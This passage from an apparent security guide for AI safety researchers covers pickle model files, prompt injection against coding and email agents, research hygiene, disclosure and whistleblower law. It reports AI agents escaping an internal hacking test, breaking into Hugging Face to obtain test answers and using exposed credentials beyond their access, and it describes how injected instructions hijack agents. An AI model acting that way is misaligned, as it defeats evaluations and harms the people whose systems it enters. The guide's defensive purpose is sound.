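Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in 9.3 percent, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Developers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, according to *PickleBall* (2025), so researchers have to make sure their program loads the safetensors file.

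Scanners can check a pickle file before anyone opens it, but they can raise many false alarms or miss attacks. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. People who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them. Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms but missed every example of an attack that the researchers had discovered. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. They built both the scanner and the test, so the scanner may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

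Restricted loaders are a better fallback. They open a pickle file but refuse any function that isn't on an approved list. But they also reject some harmless models. PickleBall, one such loader, failed to open 51 of 252 in its evaluation. If a restricted loader rejects a file and no safetensors version exists, the file belongs on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it.

Loading weights in the safetensors format doesn't run any code hidden in them, but some models also come with Python code that the user must run to load them. Turning on a loading option with a name like "trust remote code" lets that code run on the user's machine.

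### Prompt injection against coding and email agents

An AI agent receives both its owner's request and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell which text it should obey. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by putting instructions in an email, a code comment, a shared document or anything else the agent is likely to read.

In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports posted on its GitHub page. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that instructions in a report's title could have tricked the agent into running an attacker's code, and that the attacker could then have obtained the keys for publishing Cline's software.

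The security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline on 1 January 2026. The company didn't act until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key. On 17 February somebody used the surviving key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

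Cline called the addition harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That understates the risk of an agent that has full access to a computer without the owner knowing it is there. Whoever published it could instead have stolen every user's keys.

Attackers can also leave instructions on the victim's own computer. Coding agents look for files with names such as AGENTS.md, where programmers describe how they want the agent to work. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the company Forever Security reported in October 2026 that it had found a planted one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions to install a known malicious package. The company said it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't work out how the file had got there.

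Established companies have also sent agents unwanted instructions. Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts to obtain data from users' computers, as part of its measures against abuse. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company would stop.

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take the harmful action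 and keep any sign of it out of its reply.

The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against coding agents, 3.1 percent against agents that operated a computer by clicking on the screen, and 4.8 percent against agents that used tools such as email.

These rates are hard to apply to real life because the contestants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they needed, which real attackers seldom do. The models are about a year old, and attacks probably work less often on newer ones. When the researchers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

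However, an attacker can keep trying. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, contestants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. An agent that reads a hundred strangers' messages a day needs some protection besides its own judgement. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from influencing their decisions.

An agent can also leak secrets when nobody is attacking it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's environment variables, where programmers often keep keys, and leaked live passwords. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep keys where the agent can't read them.

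### What the Hugging Face intrusion meant for its users

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and searched for the test's answers.

One concern for users was whether the models and packages they had downloaded were still safe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and had checked its published packages and found them clean. So users had no reason to delete their downloads.

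Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted on the link blog skybrian, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. They also read some records of searches. This may worry safety evaluators more than most users, because evaluators tend to keep unpublished test answers in private datasets, and the agents broke in to get such answers. A test no longer measures much once its answers have leaked, so it is better to keep them offline or encrypted.

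Finally, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access keys and review recent account activity. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported an independent finding that the agents had earlier taken over two users' accounts and sent files through them. OpenAI said its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data. Attackers can therefore use an exposed key to attack someone else through the owner's account, even if the owner's files don't interest them.

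Hugging Face had also been breached in 2024. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reported that the company suspected intruders had reached keys stored in its hosted apps, and that it urged users to switch to keys with narrower permissions. Users who switched had less at risk in the 2026 breach.

### Setting up a safer research computer

The steps below take a day or two in all, and the first two take under an hour. They are ordered roughly by benefit relative to effort.

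1. **Pin every version.** A lock file lists the exact version of each package and a fingerprint of its contents, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. Tools such as uv create one with a single command. PyPI notes that the popular command "pip freeze" isn't a substitute, because it records versions without fingerprints.
2. **Set a waiting period.** The Python installers uv and pip can refuse any package newer than, say, three days. A setting that covers the whole computer also catches packages that arrive indirectly, as LiteLLM did on McMahon's laptop.
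3. **Run projects in containers or on separate machines.** A container is a walled-off environment in which a program sees only the files its owner shares with it. Share the project folder, and leave out the home folder and SSH keys. A container uses the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let malware out. Code from a complete stranger should run on a rented machine that the researcher deletes afterwards.
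4. **Give each project its own keys, with narrow permissions and short lives.** A key that can only query one model and expires tonight is of little use to a thief next week. Keep long-lived keys in a password manager, away from the project's files. After revoking a key, try to use it. Cline's staff checked a web page that showed no active keys, while the stolen one still worked.
5. **Set spending limits.** A thief with a model key can run up thousands of dollars in charges overnight. Many cloud companies' "budgets" only send a warning, so look for a limit that actually stops the spending, or use a prepaid balance.
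6. **Require approval before an agent does anything hard to undo.** This includes installing software, sending messages, publishing, paying and deleting. Read the actual command or email, because a hijacked agent's summary may leave out the important part.

A person who has to approve an agent's actions fifty times a day soon stops reading the requests. It is more practical to run the agent in a container where it can freely edit files and run tests, and to require approval only for actions that reach the outside world. An agent that reads strangers' messages shouldn't also be able to read private files and send data out without approval. For example, a policy analyst could let an agent summarise incoming mail but give it no way to reply. Nobody should start an agent in the Downloads folder, because many of the files there come from other people.

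Plugins for agents need the same care as packages, and pinning them hasn't always worked. In September 2026, security researchers disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check whether a plugin's code matched the version the user had pinned (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). The best protection is to install few plugins and keep the agent up to date.

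A researcher who discovers that they installed a poisoned package should assume that the attackers have every key on that computer. Uninstalling the package doesn't make those keys safe again. The researcher should disconnect the computer, switch to another one, and revoke the keys, starting with those that can publish code or spend money. The last step is to reinstall the operating system on the affected computer.

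### Waiting for releases to prove safe, or patching quickly

The case for waiting to install new releases rests on how quickly people find malware in popular packages. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one programmer into giving up a login and added malware to a group of packages that together had over 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions stayed up for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. GitHub also cites a review of 21 well-known attacks since 2018, most of which a waiting period could have stopped. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, a security engineer, looked at ten attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. Both samples include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they make waiting look somewhat more effective than it is.

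The security consultant John Strand objects that waiting to install a new version helps only if malware is obvious. In comments to the security company ReversingLabs, Strand pointed to XZ Utils, a compression tool that an attacker spent years preparing to sabotage. A three-day wait does not protect against an attacker that patient. Strand also warned that waiting can delay an urgent security fix.

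Waiting also creates a free-rider problem, because if everyone waits three days, malware may go unnoticed for three days. The LiteLLM case lends this worry some support, since the alarm came from an engineer whose laptop had installed the bad version within minutes. But security companies scan new packages without using them in their own work, and PyPI lets a group of trusted reporters trigger an automatic quarantine, as happened with telnyx. Some people will also always keep the default of not waiting.

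The strongest objection in practice is that a waiting period delays urgent fixes, but an exception for security fixes answers it fairly well. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days for ordinary updates but not for security fixes. An exception like this should depend on a published warning about the old version, since an attacker can call any release a "critical security update". The researcher can then install the fixed version by hand and leave the waiting period on for everything else.

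How long to wait before updating also depends on what the software does. Attackers can target a server on the open internet within a day or two of learning about a flaw, so its owner should install fixes at once. A plotting package on a laptop behind a home router is much harder to reach, so a fix for it can usually wait a week. Phones, browsers and operating systems should keep updating automatically, because their makers control what goes into each release. For research packages, three days seems a sensible minimum wait. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) argues that waiting a week causes developers very little trouble, though Semgrep sells security tools.

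### The blast radius of one bad package

Suppose the outside evaluator from the earlier examples installs a package like the poisoned LiteLLM. In the first setup, everything is on one laptop. In the second, the package runs in a container on a rented machine with one project's code and one key, which expires after eight hours and has a $50 spending limit. In this setup, the evaluator reads email and tests the unreleased model on other machines. The invented figures below show the damage in lost working days, including harm to other people.

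| What the malware reaches | One laptop | Separated setup |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the unreleased model | 200 | 0 |
| Notes and unpublished results | 150 | 5 |
| Email, through a stolen session | 60 | 0 |
| Cloud account | 40 | 1 |
| Key for publishing code to colleagues | 40 | 0 |
| Replacing keys and reinstalling | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **500** | **7** |

If the chance of such an infection is 4 percent a year, the expected annual loss is 20 days on the laptop and about a quarter of a day on the separated setup. If the separation takes two days to build and adds a day and a half of work each year, then three and a half days of work in the first year reduce the expected loss by nearly 20 days.

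If the waiting period stops eight in ten bad packages, the chance of infection falls to 0.8 percent and the expected loss on the laptop falls to four days. The setting takes five minutes to turn on and saves an expected 16 days, so the evaluator should turn it on first. Separation would then save only about four more days, barely more than the time it takes in the first year.

A container is still worth setting up for this evaluator, because a loss of 500 days could end a small organisation, and the average loss doesn't reflect that risk. A container also limits the damage from a malicious model file or a hijacked agent, while the waiting period doesn't protect against either. A student whose laptop holds only public data and one low-value API key has much less to gain from a container, and can reasonably stop after pinning versions, setting the waiting period and capping the key's spending.

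## Deciding what to write down, share, keep and publish

An intruder who gets into a laptop can take only the files on it. In the invented example of the poisoned package, notes and unpublished results accounted for 150 of the 500 lost days, and the evaluator probably didn't need all of those notes. Practicing information hygiene before an attack reduces the damage, and most of it takes only a little thought at the right moment.

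### Four decisions, with a test for each

A record is worth making if the work would go worse without it. An evaluator has to record the model version, the settings and the results, or nobody can check the findings. A policy analyst rarely needs to record which official explained a draft bill; "committee staff, March" is usually enough. Anyone who runs an AI note-taking app in a meeting decides for everyone there that the conversation will be recorded.

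**Who needs the information?** For each recipient, the sender should be able to name a task that the recipient couldn't do without it. That the recipient might find it interesting isn't a good enough reason. If someone needs one file, the sender should share that file rather than the whole folder.

A file's owner should name an event after which nobody will need the file, such as the publication of a paper, and delete it then. It is easiest to choose this event when creating the file, because reviewing a large number of old documents later is tedious. Owners must keep contracts and financial records for as long as the law requires, and nobody should delete anything that may be evidence in a legal dispute.

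**Should it be public?** Before publishing, the author compares what most readers would gain with what the most dangerous reader could do with the work. Someone who shares a file too widely inside a team can partly undo the mistake, but publication is permanent. An author who is unsure loses little by waiting a week and asking a colleague. Secrecy is a poor default, though, because safety research does little good if nobody reads it.

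### Three levels of sensitivity

Asking all four questions about every file would take too long. A small organisation can answer them once for each of three levels, and then only has to choose a level for each file.

| Level | Examples | Who may see it | Storage and lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Published papers, reading notes, code for public tests | Anyone | Anywhere, for as long as it is useful |
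| **Internal** | Drafts, budgets, candid reviews of other people's work, most meeting notes | The organisation or project team | A shared drive; review a year after the project ends |
| **Restricted** | Logins to unreleased models, dangerous outputs, unfixed flaws, names of confidential sources, unpublished test questions | People on a written list | Encrypted storage or the AI company's own test environment; delete after a named event |

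The restricted level works only if it covers few documents. People who need permission for everything start sending files through their personal accounts, which is worse than having no levels. It often helps to move a single sensitive paragraph to a separate file so that the rest of the document can stay unrestricted. A document's level should also be lowered over time, for example when the company announces the model it describes.

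### LessWrong's warning to its users

Many AI safety researchers draft posts and exchange private messages on LessWrong, a discussion site run by a small team called Lightcone. In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a site administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, asking users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages.

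The site stores users' email addresses, private messages, unpublished drafts, earlier versions of posts and scrambled copies of their passwords. It also keeps their votes, bookmarks, reading history and moderation records, and anything they have typed into its two AI chat features. Some users have given it a location to hear about nearby events. The site keeps comments even after users delete them.

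The administrator explained that the team works like an early-stage startup and often chooses speed over security. It treats some data as private "in a social sense", but doesn't see storing secrets as its job. It had no immediate plans to change this, though it might pay for a full security audit if audits became cheaper. This is a reasonable choice for a discussion forum, and the warning lets users decide what to put there.

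According to the administrator, thieves would most likely search a stolen database for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and keys to AI models. Anyone who had put a password or key in a draft or message should replace that password or key. The administrator thought an attack by someone with a grudge was unlikely, and guessed that well under half of data breaches lead to the data circulating publicly.

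These reassurances apply less to AI safety researchers than to other users. The administrator wrote the post's wider security advice for people without highly sensitive corporate secrets, and admitted in a footnote that this left out many likely readers, including staff at AI companies and evaluation organisations. One commenter argued that drafts and messages on the site would be valuable to anyone interested in AI, because so many AI researchers use it.

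Another commenter, who had worked in information security, doubted that Mythos changed much. The commenter said the model was good at finding flaws in source code, but nobody could simply point it at a website. But LessWrong publishes its source code, and its team replied that it had searched the code with recent models and found some vulnerabilities.

### The argument over deleting old messages

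LessWrong mostly declines to delete users' data. An administrator explained that nearly all of it supports some feature of the site, so deleting it reliably, including from backups, would take many months of engineering. A private conversation also belongs to everyone in it, so deleting it affects other people. Other sites have often already copied public posts. A long-standing user with a compelling case can still ask, and the team might delete private messages after giving the other participants time to save copies.

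One commenter, apparently the essayist Gwern (a later reply called their proposal "the gwern plan"), found this too complacent. They argued that leaks are irreversible and that some LessWrong users go on to important jobs, where even an innocent old message could be used against them. They proposed that LessWrong email users a copy of their old messages, and a month later delete everything from before 2026. From then on, it would delete conversations after a year of inactivity. The copies would be safer in people's inboxes than on LessWrong, because the main email providers have much better security.

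A member of the team replied that they would be very sad to come back to a site after a year or two and find their messages gone. They had at first missed that the plan included a copy for each user. That reduced the downside, but they still found the plan too annoying, and put the chance of someone publishing users' messages below 5 percent. They said hackers had more to gain from any passwords and keys in the messages, while publishing the messages was legally risky and not very rewarding. Another reader suggested adopting the plan if messages started leaking from other platforms, and was told that something like that seemed reasonable.

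Other commenters disagreed about deletion in general. One pointed out that code for deleting a user's data already existed, though the site didn't seem to offer it to users. They added that European data protection law doesn't require immediate deletion from every backup. Another urged the team to keep public posts, because their own notes linked to a 2018 post and a 2010 comment. LessWrong holds an annual review of older posts, so it has more reason than most forums to keep them.

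The case for keeping public posts is strong, since deleting them breaks links and rarely removes every copy. The case is weaker for private messages. The 5 percent estimate covers only an attacker who publishes them, but a spy would read them quietly, like the hackers who forwarded university emails to a Gmail account. The estimate is therefore little reason for an evaluator or a policy analyst to feel safe. Waiting for leaks elsewhere also assumes that LessWrong won't be among the first sites attacked.

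Gwern's plan also has a weakness, because it would put another copy of each conversation in at least two inboxes, and TA419 attacked inboxes. While the argument continues, users can replace any keys they have ever sent through the site and, as one commenter advised, use Signal for sensitive conversations.

### When true information is dangerous

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of an information hazard and sorted such hazards into types. Three of these types matter most for deciding what to publish.

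A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. A researcher who reveals that a certain kind of attack works tells others what to try, even without giving the prompt. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

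The type of hazard affects what an author should leave out. Removing the prompt from a paper protects against a data hazard but does little if the idea is the dangerous part. Redaction probably also delays misuse less than it did in 2011, because a capable AI model can often work out missing details from a hint. For an attention hazard, the best course may be to say nothing, since Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often draw attention to it.

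### What secrecy cost MIRI and Conjecture

In November 2018 Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that a deeper understanding of how minds work could help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without constantly asking themselves whether it was safe to publish.

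Under the policy, outsiders could give little feedback because they hadn't seen the work, and donors had less information for judging MIRI's progress. MIRI also used the announcement to recruit staff, but could describe the research to candidates only in outline.

In December 2020 MIRI said this research effort had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Outside critics might have spotted a dead end sooner if the work had been public, but secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the problems were very hard and published research often fails too. MIRI later put most of its effort into policy and public communication, which can't be done in secret.

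Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more selective policy in July 2022. It classed each project as secret (only named individuals could know about it), private (a defined group could) or public (anyone could). This let Conjecture publish harmless work quickly, and it released several pieces on the inner workings of neural networks later that year. But staff had to check what they could discuss, even with colleagues. Conjecture has since changed its research direction, and some of its leaders turned to campaigning for limits on AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the policy ever kept anything dangerous from spreading.

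MIRI's experience suggests that making secrecy the default for a whole research programme is risky, though one case is weak evidence. A small group would do better to restrict particular files, name the person who can lift each restriction, and show the work to one or two outside experts who agree to keep it confidential. These experts can catch at least some of the mistakes that public readers would have found.

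### Reporting a flaw in a model

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually follow *coordinated disclosure*. They tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The usual period in software security is about 90 days. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November.

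The deadline gives the developer a reason to act. Cline, for instance, did not act on Adnan Khan's private warning about its bug-sorting agent until Khan went public.

Flaws in AI models are often harder to handle than ordinary software bugs. A developer may make a model refuse one prompt while many variations still work, and the same prompt may also work on rival models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text strings designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and they told the companies before publishing. Researchers should therefore try a new attack on several models, where the terms allow it, and warn every developer affected. If a model's weights are already public, nobody can recall the copies, so it may be right to withhold the exact prompt for longer or permanently.

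A useful report gives the model version, the date, the exact input, how often the attack works and the planned publication date. It describes harmful output without including it. Small organisations especially need clear steps to reproduce the problem. LessWrong, for example, has no bug bounty programme, asks people not to probe its live site without permission, and says it is unlikely to answer an unsolicited report that it can't easily verify.

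### Keeping test questions out of training data

Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because developers train models on text from the web. A model that has seen the answers to a biology exam may look more capable than it is. Tests of behaviour can produce a more dangerous error, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well only in that scenario and so look safer than it is.

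Some test makers add a *canary string*, a long random code that marks a document so developers can leave it out of training. It works only if developers filter for it and everyone who quotes the questions copies it too, and neither is certain. In 2024 the researcher Jozdien reported that an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce the canary string from BIG-bench, a well-known set of tests, so documents containing it had evidently reached the training data.

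It is safer for test makers to publish a few sample questions and restrict the rest. They can store the restricted questions in an encrypted archive, which web crawlers can't read. Nobody should paste these questions into an ordinary chatbot account, because the company may train on conversations unless the user has turned that off. Outsiders can't check restricted questions for mistakes, so test makers should let a few independent reviewers see the full set.

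### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality becomes much harder when a researcher learns something that outsiders may need to know. In a 2024 open letter, AI company employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They said ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated, The Hill reported.

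Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

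OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that OpenAI also spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

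The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts on social media:

- **Korbak** was told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
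- **Balesni** was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and Balesni checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** was told that the problem was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting. Wang says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

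The three also deny having leaked information to the press about a new OpenAI model. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats a report that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal.

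Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the rules changed as they worked. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule about confidential documents but none about what to tell an auditor during an emergency. OpenAI could settle some of this by describing the kind of information involved without revealing it.

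Anyone whose job includes talking to outsiders should ask for written permission that names the people, topics and channels, and save the reply. The permission should also mention disappearing messages, because an employer may see them as a way to hide evidence. Someone with access to another person's inbox should refuse to have it merged with their own, and should keep asking until their access is removed.

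The researchers want OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That seems a modest request, and it would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people who report dangers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer may not prevent or punish reports by a "covered employee" to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's safety rules.

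Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. An employee whose only concern is that a company was careless with a test may not meet this standard.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report violations of it. When no law has been broken, only covered employees are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed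 to provoke it and makes a catastrophe more likely. Many safety researchers are therefore probably covered, but LawAI considers the category ambiguous, so they can't rely on this protection when deciding whether to report a risk.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. The company must update the whistleblower monthly and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who sues under the law and wins can recover legal fees.

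Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so an outside evaluator can't count on them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The list of people an employee may report to doesn't include journalists, METR or researchers at other companies. SB 53 alone would therefore probably not protect a conversation like Korbak's with METR, whatever the truth about the dismissals.

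Other laws fill some of the gaps. A 2016 US trade secrets law shields employees and contractors from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected legal violation. The law doesn't stop a company from ending a contract. The EU's whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors, are broader and allow public disclosure in limited circumstances.

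When an employee reports a danger, the order of steps can determine whether they are protected. The safest first step is to call a lawyer who represents employees, using a personal phone. The next is usually to report through the internal channel or to a government authority, giving only the facts needed to explain the danger. Copying thousands of files as proof can put a good case at risk and expose other people's secrets.

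### An evaluator's notes, from first meeting to public report

The evaluator from the earlier examples is about to spend three weeks with an unreleased model, including a version without safeguards. Before the first meeting, the evaluator asks the company to state in writing which colleagues may know about the work, which channels to use, what the public report may contain, and whom to contact about an urgent danger. The evaluator also asks for a clause stating that nothing in the contract prevents reporting to a government authority.

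At the first meeting, nobody turns on a note-taking app. The company mentions its planned release date, but the evaluator writes down only the date when testing ends, because that is all they need. Since the notes omit the release date and use a neutral project name instead of the model's name, they can all go on one page marked internal.

Test transcripts stay in the company's test environment at the restricted level. Two named colleagues get a weekly summary of the results, for example, that the model gave usable answers to 14 of 50 dangerous questions. The summary leaves out the questions and answers because the colleagues need only the number to plan the following week.

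On day nine, the evaluator finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of the normal version and reports it the same day through the agreed channel. The prompt might also work on a rival's public model, but the evaluator found it under a confidentiality agreement, so they ask the company for permission to warn the rival. They also propose publishing a description of the flaw in 90 days.

On day fifteen, the evaluator's contact says the release will go ahead even though the model seems able to evade the company's monitoring. The evaluator writes a dated, factual account that leaves out any dangerous outputs, and the head of the evaluator's organisation takes it to the company's safety lead. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they speak to a lawyer before telling anyone else, since contractors have less legal protection than employees. In this example, the company delays the release by two weeks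 and fixes the monitoring.

When the evaluator's access ends, the company revokes the login. The evaluator keeps the final results, the method, the exact model version and the written permissions, and deletes rough notes and superseded drafts. The company agrees to store the transcripts for a year in case someone questions the findings. The evaluator keeps a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the transcript files that will no longer match if anyone alters them. This lets the evaluator detect tampering without holding the dangerous text.

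The company reviews the draft of the public report for confidential details but has no say over the conclusions, and the evaluator keeps a list of the changes the company requests. The report comes out on the day of the model's release and contains the results, the method, three sample questions and a general description of the monitoring problem. It also states that the evaluator has withheld the remaining questions, the dangerous answers and one unfixed flaw, so readers know what they can't check.

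Ninety days after the flaw report, the company has fixed the flaw, and the evaluator publishes a description of it. The evaluator leaves out the prompt because it still works on an older model whose weights anyone can download. When the year is up and nobody has challenged the findings, the company deletes the transcripts. The unpublished questions stay in the encrypted archive for testing the next model.

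## Judging the risks of social media

Researchers who think hard about what to put in a paper often give little thought to their social media profiles, which a spy may find more useful. A profile shows where its owner works, whom they know and what kind of invitation would appeal to them. Social media sites also determine much of what their users read.

Social media creates two risks. Attackers can use public profiles, posts and contact lists to plan how to approach a target, and intelligence services have done so thousands of times. Whoever controls a feed could also try to change what its readers believe. Feeds measurably affect opinion, but there is much less evidence that anyone can use them to steer specific people, as some people in AI safety fear.

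### How public facts become a convincing message

Suppose an attacker wants to reach the policy analyst from the earlier examples. The think tank's staff page gives the analyst's email address. LinkedIn shows an old job in a Senate office and a connection to a former official. On X, the analyst mentioned that they are speaking at a conference in Brussels next week. In a forum comment, the analyst complained that nobody had worked out what it would cost to license large AI models.

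None of these details is sensitive, but together they are enough for a convincing phishing email. The sender says the former official recommended the analyst, suggests coffee in Brussels and offers funding for an estimate of what a licensing scheme would cost. Only the recommendation and the offer are false. The Braunschweig phishing trial showed that AI can now do this research cheaply.

Contact lists help an attacker look familiar, but a mutual connection shows only that somebody else accepted a connection request. In 2019 the Associated Press investigated a LinkedIn profile in the name of Katie Jones, who supposedly worked at a Washington think tank. The profile had 52 connections, including a senior State Department official, but Jones didn't exist, and experts concluded that a computer had generated the photo.

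Many apps offer to find friends by uploading the phone's address book. An analyst who agrees gives the company the names of any confidential sources listed there, and the app may suggest those sources to the analyst's colleagues. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that Facebook had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another as friends.

In an hour, a researcher can hide the connections list, delete uploaded contacts and remove the names of current clients and unreleased projects. They can also wait until a trip is over to post about it. In the invented risk table, an analyst with a security key still loses an expected three days a year to phishing. If trimming the profile prevents a tenth of that loss, it saves more than two hours a year. It also leaves less information for anyone planning to dox the analyst.

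Removing everything would be a mistake for most people, because journalists, funders and future colleagues rely on the same facts.

### Recruiters who work for intelligence services

Some attackers want a long relationship and never ask for a password. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was recruiting through job sites. Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes the usual stages:

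1. A fake consultancy, think tank or personnel firm advertises for a policy or defence analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork. It ranks the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter may ask about the candidate's government contacts.
3. The candidate writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade.
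4. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for the next report. At some point the conversation moves to an encrypted app.
5. The candidate receives a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of somebody they have never met. More sensitive material earns more.

A candidate can complete the first three stages without doing anything wrong, and by the fourth they have an income to lose. The bulletin lists academics, journalists and think tank employees among the people at risk, because they may have indirect access to government information. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, wrote that the warning matched its reporters' experience. The US government's counterintelligence centre had issued a similar warning about fake consultancies, headhunters and think tanks a year earlier (NCSC, 2025).

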